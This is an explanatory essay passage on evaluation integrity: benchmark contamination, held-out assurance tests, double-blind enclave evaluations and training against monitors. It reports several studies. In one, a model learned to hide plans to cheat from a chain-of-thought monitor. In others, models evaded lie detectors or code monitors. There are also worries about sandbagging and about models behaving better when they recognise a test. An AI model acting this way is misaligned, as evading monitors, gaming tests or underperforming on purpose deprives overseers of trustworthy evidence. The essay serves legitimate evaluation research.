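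The wrong answers are more informative than the score. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the hidden rules in Kimi's reasoning, edited a task to contradict one of those rules, but Kimi kept applying the old rule. This is hard to explain unless the model had learned the rule somewhere else.

MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, applies the idea to long programming tasks. It changes either the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase file names. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

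Both models kept about four fifths of their original score, so most of their ability on the familiar tasks was real. The missing fifth is harder to interpret. DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which Epoch AI notes should limit contamination. The models may still have seen the tasks once they were published. Or they may have trained on many similar tasks and picked up habits that fail when a requirement is unusual. Developers call this "benchmaxxing", and it can happen without leaked questions.

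The altered tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images were, and one model's scores can't show whether a drop comes from extra difficulty or lost familiarity. A comparison model that could not have seen the original tasks can help. If it drops by 4 points and the suspect model by 15, familiarity probably explains about 11 of the 15. This works best when the two models are about equally good, because extra difficulty usually hurts a weaker model more. The published MaxxBench comparison has no such model and no margins of error, so the drops of 13.3 and 15.8 are best read as upper estimates of how much familiarity raised the scores, and chance could have shifted them by a few points either way.

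Scores on a new edition of a benchmark are even harder to interpret. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version of its coding test and 45.5% on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. But Cognition deliberately made the new tasks harder, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The models' ranking is a little more informative. Of the six models with scores on both versions, five kept the same order relative to one another, while SWE-2 fell from third to last. SWE-2 may have fitted the old test more closely than the others had, or it may just be worse at large changes. Testing the models on slightly altered versions of the old tasks would help to show which.

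## Keeping some tests out of the loop

Altered questions can reveal that a developer has fitted a model to a test, but only after it has happened. To prevent it, the developer can keep some tests away from the people who improve the model. Ai2 did a simple version of this by leaving four benchmarks unused until it released the Olmo 3 base model. But those benchmarks were public, so anyone on the team could have read the questions. An assurance evaluation is stricter, because people outside the development team run it on prompts that the team can't see.

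### How a held-out check works

A careful procedure would go roughly like this:

1. People outside the development team write prompts from the safety policy, without using the development prompts as a model.
2. They store the prompts, and the model's answers to them, where the developers can't read them.
3. The developers choose a checkpoint using their own tests. The outside group then tests that checkpoint once.
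4. The group sends the full results to the people who decide on release, and a short summary to the developers.
5. The group reviews its prompts regularly and replaces any that have leaked or no longer catch anything.

Google's practice comes fairly close to this. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a later family of models, reports that the results of assurance evaluations go to Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, as part of the release review. Teams that build products on the model also receive the results, so they can add protections such as safety filters.

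The developers receive only high-level findings. One published example is that the Gemini 2.5 models made fewer ungrounded inferences about people in pictures, such as guessing someone's level of education, than Gemini 1.5 did. Developers learn from this that these errors have become less frequent, but not which pictures still cause them.

For the first Gemini models, Google generated one pool of adversarial prompts and split it between the development and assurance sets. If prompts in the two sets are rewordings of the same seed prompt, a model that has learned to refuse one will probably refuse the other. Comparing scores on the two sets can therefore reveal overfitting to particular prompts, but not to the style of the whole pool. Assigning each seed and all its variations to one set would help, and having different people write the two sets of seeds would help more.

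Test writers also need to know the setting they are testing. Weidinger and colleagues warn that developers can't always test a model in other languages by translating English prompts, because many harms take different forms in different cultures. They also recommend human testers who adapt to the model's answers during a conversation. Developers can't prepare for such a test from a fixed list of prompts.

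Weidinger and colleagues say that benchmarks have a limited "shelf-life", so the group running the held-out tests has to keep replacing prompts. Replacing them makes trends as hard to follow as they are in Google's model cards, unless the group tests one model on both the old and new prompts each time it switches.

Developers see more test results than they publish. Fortune reported that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes. But the safety figures in Google's model cards come from automated development evaluations, the tests its developers had the most opportunity to optimise for, and the red-team results appear mainly in words. According to Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model met the launch thresholds for child safety, and testers who looked beyond the strict policies found "no egregious concerns".

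Some of this reticence makes sense because developers can read model cards too. But publishing one overall violation rate with a margin of error would reveal little about the hidden prompts and give readers much more information than "similar or improved".

### What high-level findings give away

Suppose the assurance group tells the developers only whether the model passed in each of six policy categories. Each report then has 64 possible forms, and four rounds have about 17 million possible sequences of reports. For a test with 1,000 prompts, the worst-case formula for reused test sets gives a margin of error of about 10 points for the fifth model, compared with 4.3 points for a model that the team fixed before it received any feedback. The real error is likely to be much smaller, but even six pass-or-fail results per round can make the test less reliable.

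The larger effect is probably on where the developers put their effort. A finding that medical advice needs work is supposed to lead to more training on medical advice, and much of the resulting improvement may be real. But even if no prompts leak, the test can come to understate how often the model breaks the policy. Suppose a model breaks the policy on 8% of prompts in each of ten sensitive subjects, and the hidden test covers five of them. If the team uses the findings to reduce the rate to 2% in those five, and the rate in the others stays at 8%, the test will show 2% while the average over all ten is 5%.

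Repeated attempts can also let an unsafe checkpoint pass by luck. Suppose a checkpoint is slightly too unsafe and should fail, but has a 10% chance of passing anyway. If a team submits five such checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. Even if the team is told only that a checkpoint failed, it can use that result as feedback for the next attempt.

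An assurance group can limit this by allowing only a few runs and replacing the prompts in any category it has commented on. The reusable holdout does something similar with a formal budget. The group can also keep a second set of prompts for the final decision and tell the developers nothing about the results. That is expensive, and the developers then have to fix a rejected model without knowing what was wrong with it.

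### The double-blind pilot

Keeping prompts secret is harder when the testers work for another organisation. If they send their prompts to the developer's servers, the developer could read them or accidentally train on them. If the developer hands over the model, it risks losing valuable property. Testers have mostly relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs.

On 27 August 2026, Google announced a technical alternative, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe as a cryptographic "box". The box is a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key. The key stays inside the hardware, so even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read what the enclave is doing. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a technical paper from November, set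 out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
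4. If their programs have to work together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
5. Both upload their real material in encrypted form. Either can black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each reviews the other's code, and nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

Blacked-out code could copy the prompts and send them out, so the method allows it to use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the prompts will stay private without seeing how the model works.

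Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

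OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the non-profit's software, PySyft, coordinated the uploads and approvals. OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, but that trial had nothing secret to protect because it ran GPT-2, a public model from 2019, on five rows of a public data set.

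The 2026 pilot fell short of the full design in ways that Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only approved open-source operations would have been too much work, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also can't rebuild every part of the enclave's software to confirm that it matches the published source. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

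The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against the user. Here the cloud provider was Google, whose own model was being tested, so an evaluator still had to trust Google. But a secret leak would have required much more than a forgotten setting in a log file. The method is therefore a real improvement for preventing accidental contamination, which is probably the more common problem.

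The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required. Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code is slow, so a company is unlikely to do this for every checkpoint. The pilot used a single GPU, but a large model would need an encrypted cluster.

### What secrecy leaves unsolved

An enclave hides the prompts but not the subject of the test. A developer who knows that a benchmark covers cyberattacks and self-harm can generate thousands of training examples on both, some of which will resemble the hidden prompts. The score alone can't show whether this training made the model safer or only fitted it to the usual style of safety benchmarks.

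Encryption also doesn't prevent overfitting through repeated runs, because a developer can overfit using only the scores, as can happen on Kaggle. The evaluator can avoid this by withholding the scores from the developer or allowing only one run.

Keeping a test secret makes its flaws harder to correct. OpenAI found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. If a hidden safety test marks sensible medical advice as a violation, neither the developer nor outside researchers can identify the mistake. Someone other than the test's author should therefore review the prompts, and the author can publish them after retiring the test.

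The evaluator also needs to know that the hidden weights belong to the right model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a hardware device that could verify this without revealing the model. The device could also help prove that a developer had run particular automated tests at regular intervals during training. The paper gives another reason to keep the tests secret: a developer could otherwise train a model to behave safely only on those tests, or to hide its abilities on them.

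No technical method can make an evaluator independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators. It says the evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, and their pay must not depend on what they find. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions give evaluators less reason to write easy tests, though they can still write poor ones.

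### Which measures to train on

Alignment tests are harder to hold out because developers have only a few ways to measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as they intend even when it could get away with doing otherwise. A judge can rate the model's answers, a monitor can read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and a probe (a small classifier) can check its internal activity for signs of deception. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sets out both sides of a dispute over whether to use such measures in training.

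Some people want developers to keep some measures out of training altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI researchers later saw this happen when they trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to cheat without making its plans obvious there.

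Bronson Schoen argues for keeping a "held out detector", a check that developers do not train on. If developers train only on behaviour, they can still read the chain of thought to find out why the behaviour improved, and if they train on that too, they can still examine the model's internal activity. Once they also train on the internal activity, a clean result could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to hide, and they have no way left to tell which. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any method that appears to work unless someone has already shown that it causes hiding, when the burden should be on showing that it does not.

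Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks this argument relies heavily on the idea of a held-out detector. All alignment training uses an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why it should be acceptable to train on answers but never on internal activity. A model's internals can also be measured in many ways. If training defeats one kind of probe, another may still work, whereas publishing a test set spoils its questions. Nanda thinks developers who train against a fixed probe can probably build a new one for evaluation. Replacing the probe every hundred steps might work better as training, but could leave a model that no probe can read.

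A made-up example by Matt MacDermott shows how a test can become less informative when developers train against it. Suppose that only 10 of 100 training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers try all 100 ideas and then test the models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalise failing the test during training, and the test is easy to evade, nearly every model learns to pass, and a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

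A second held-out test, equally accurate and with independent errors, would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, which is a strong reason to keep more than one. But the calculation holds only if the developers don't adjust their ideas after seeing which models failed. If they do, they are hill-climbing on the test, and the benefit shrinks.

Some experiments suggest that training on a good enough measure is safe. The research organisation FAR trained models with lie detectors of different quality. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, some models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, models lied less than 25% of the time. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried to hide faults in code. It found ways round each of two monitors, one that saw only the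 code and one that also saw its reasoning, but its reasoning didn't help it evade both at once.

These results favour using several strong measures over a single weak one, but they are hard to apply to a new model. The researchers knew which statements were lies, so they could calculate how many the detector caught. A developer training a more capable model wouldn't know how many of the model's new kinds of lie the detector missed, and would need a measure it had not optimised against to find out.

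The essay favours training on some measures and saving others for evaluation, ideally ones with different weaknesses. That is sensible, but leaving a measure out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Preliminary experiments in 2026 found that training on one measure can weaken a held-out measure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a hidden prompt as a test without having seen it before. Test scenarios often share familiar features, such as an invented company, a convenient password and an obvious temptation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves otherwise, even if the testers have kept the prompts secret.

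Developers now report in their safety documents on whether models can recognise tests. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash describes the model as "observant enough to correctly assess when it is in a testing environment", though unable to get round the test's restrictions. It did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of situational awareness, which measure how well a model understands its own circumstances. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) has a section on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The worry is that a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could do badly on purpose to appear harmless.

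Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, tested whether general knowledge about evaluations could change a model's safety scores. They generated about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven typical features of tests, including ethical dilemmas, placeholder text and unusual access to systems. They trained three models on these documents and compared them with control models on safety benchmarks. Two of the controls had been trained on random web pages, and the control for Nemotron came from an earlier study.

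| Model | Measure | Original | Trained on evaluation documents | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Refusals on AgentHarm | 9.7% | 30.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3 | Refusals on AgentHarm | 8.0% | 22.7% | 5.1% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Refusals on AgentHarm | 50.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% |
| Nemotron | Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 39.7% | 2.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 | Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 37.0% | 8.8% | 41.7% |
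| GLM 4.7 Flash | Harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment | 18.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Safer models refuse more harmful requests and take fewer harmful actions. The effect is large for Nemotron and Qwen3. GLM refused fewer harmful requests than before, and random web pages reduced its harmful actions just as much. Nemotron also refused 12.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 4.5%.

When Deckenbach and colleagues counted only responses in which the model didn't mention being tested, Nemotron was still safer on five of six benchmarks and Qwen3 on four. A developer who searches the chain of thought for phrases like "this looks like a test" would therefore miss much of the effect. Checking the training data for copied questions wouldn't reveal the effect either, because the documents contained none.

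It is less certain that the models behaved well only because the prompts looked like tests, since documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas could also teach a model to be more careful everywhere. The Triggers benchmark has hypothetical and realistic versions, which allows a rough check. Nemotron's refusals rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical version and only 0.5 on the realistic one, as one would expect if it were responding to signs of a test. Qwen3's refusals rose by 15 points on both. Settling the question would require a comparison with ordinary use.

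Deckenbach and colleagues recommend making tests more like ordinary use, so that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. They also suggest keeping descriptions of the testing method out of the training data, as psychologists avoid telling participants what an experiment is about. The second suggestion conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's request for openness about methods, since anything an evaluator publishes may end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators could describe a method in full to a few reviewers before the test and publish it once they have stopped using it, but models trained after that would still learn what such tests tend to look like.
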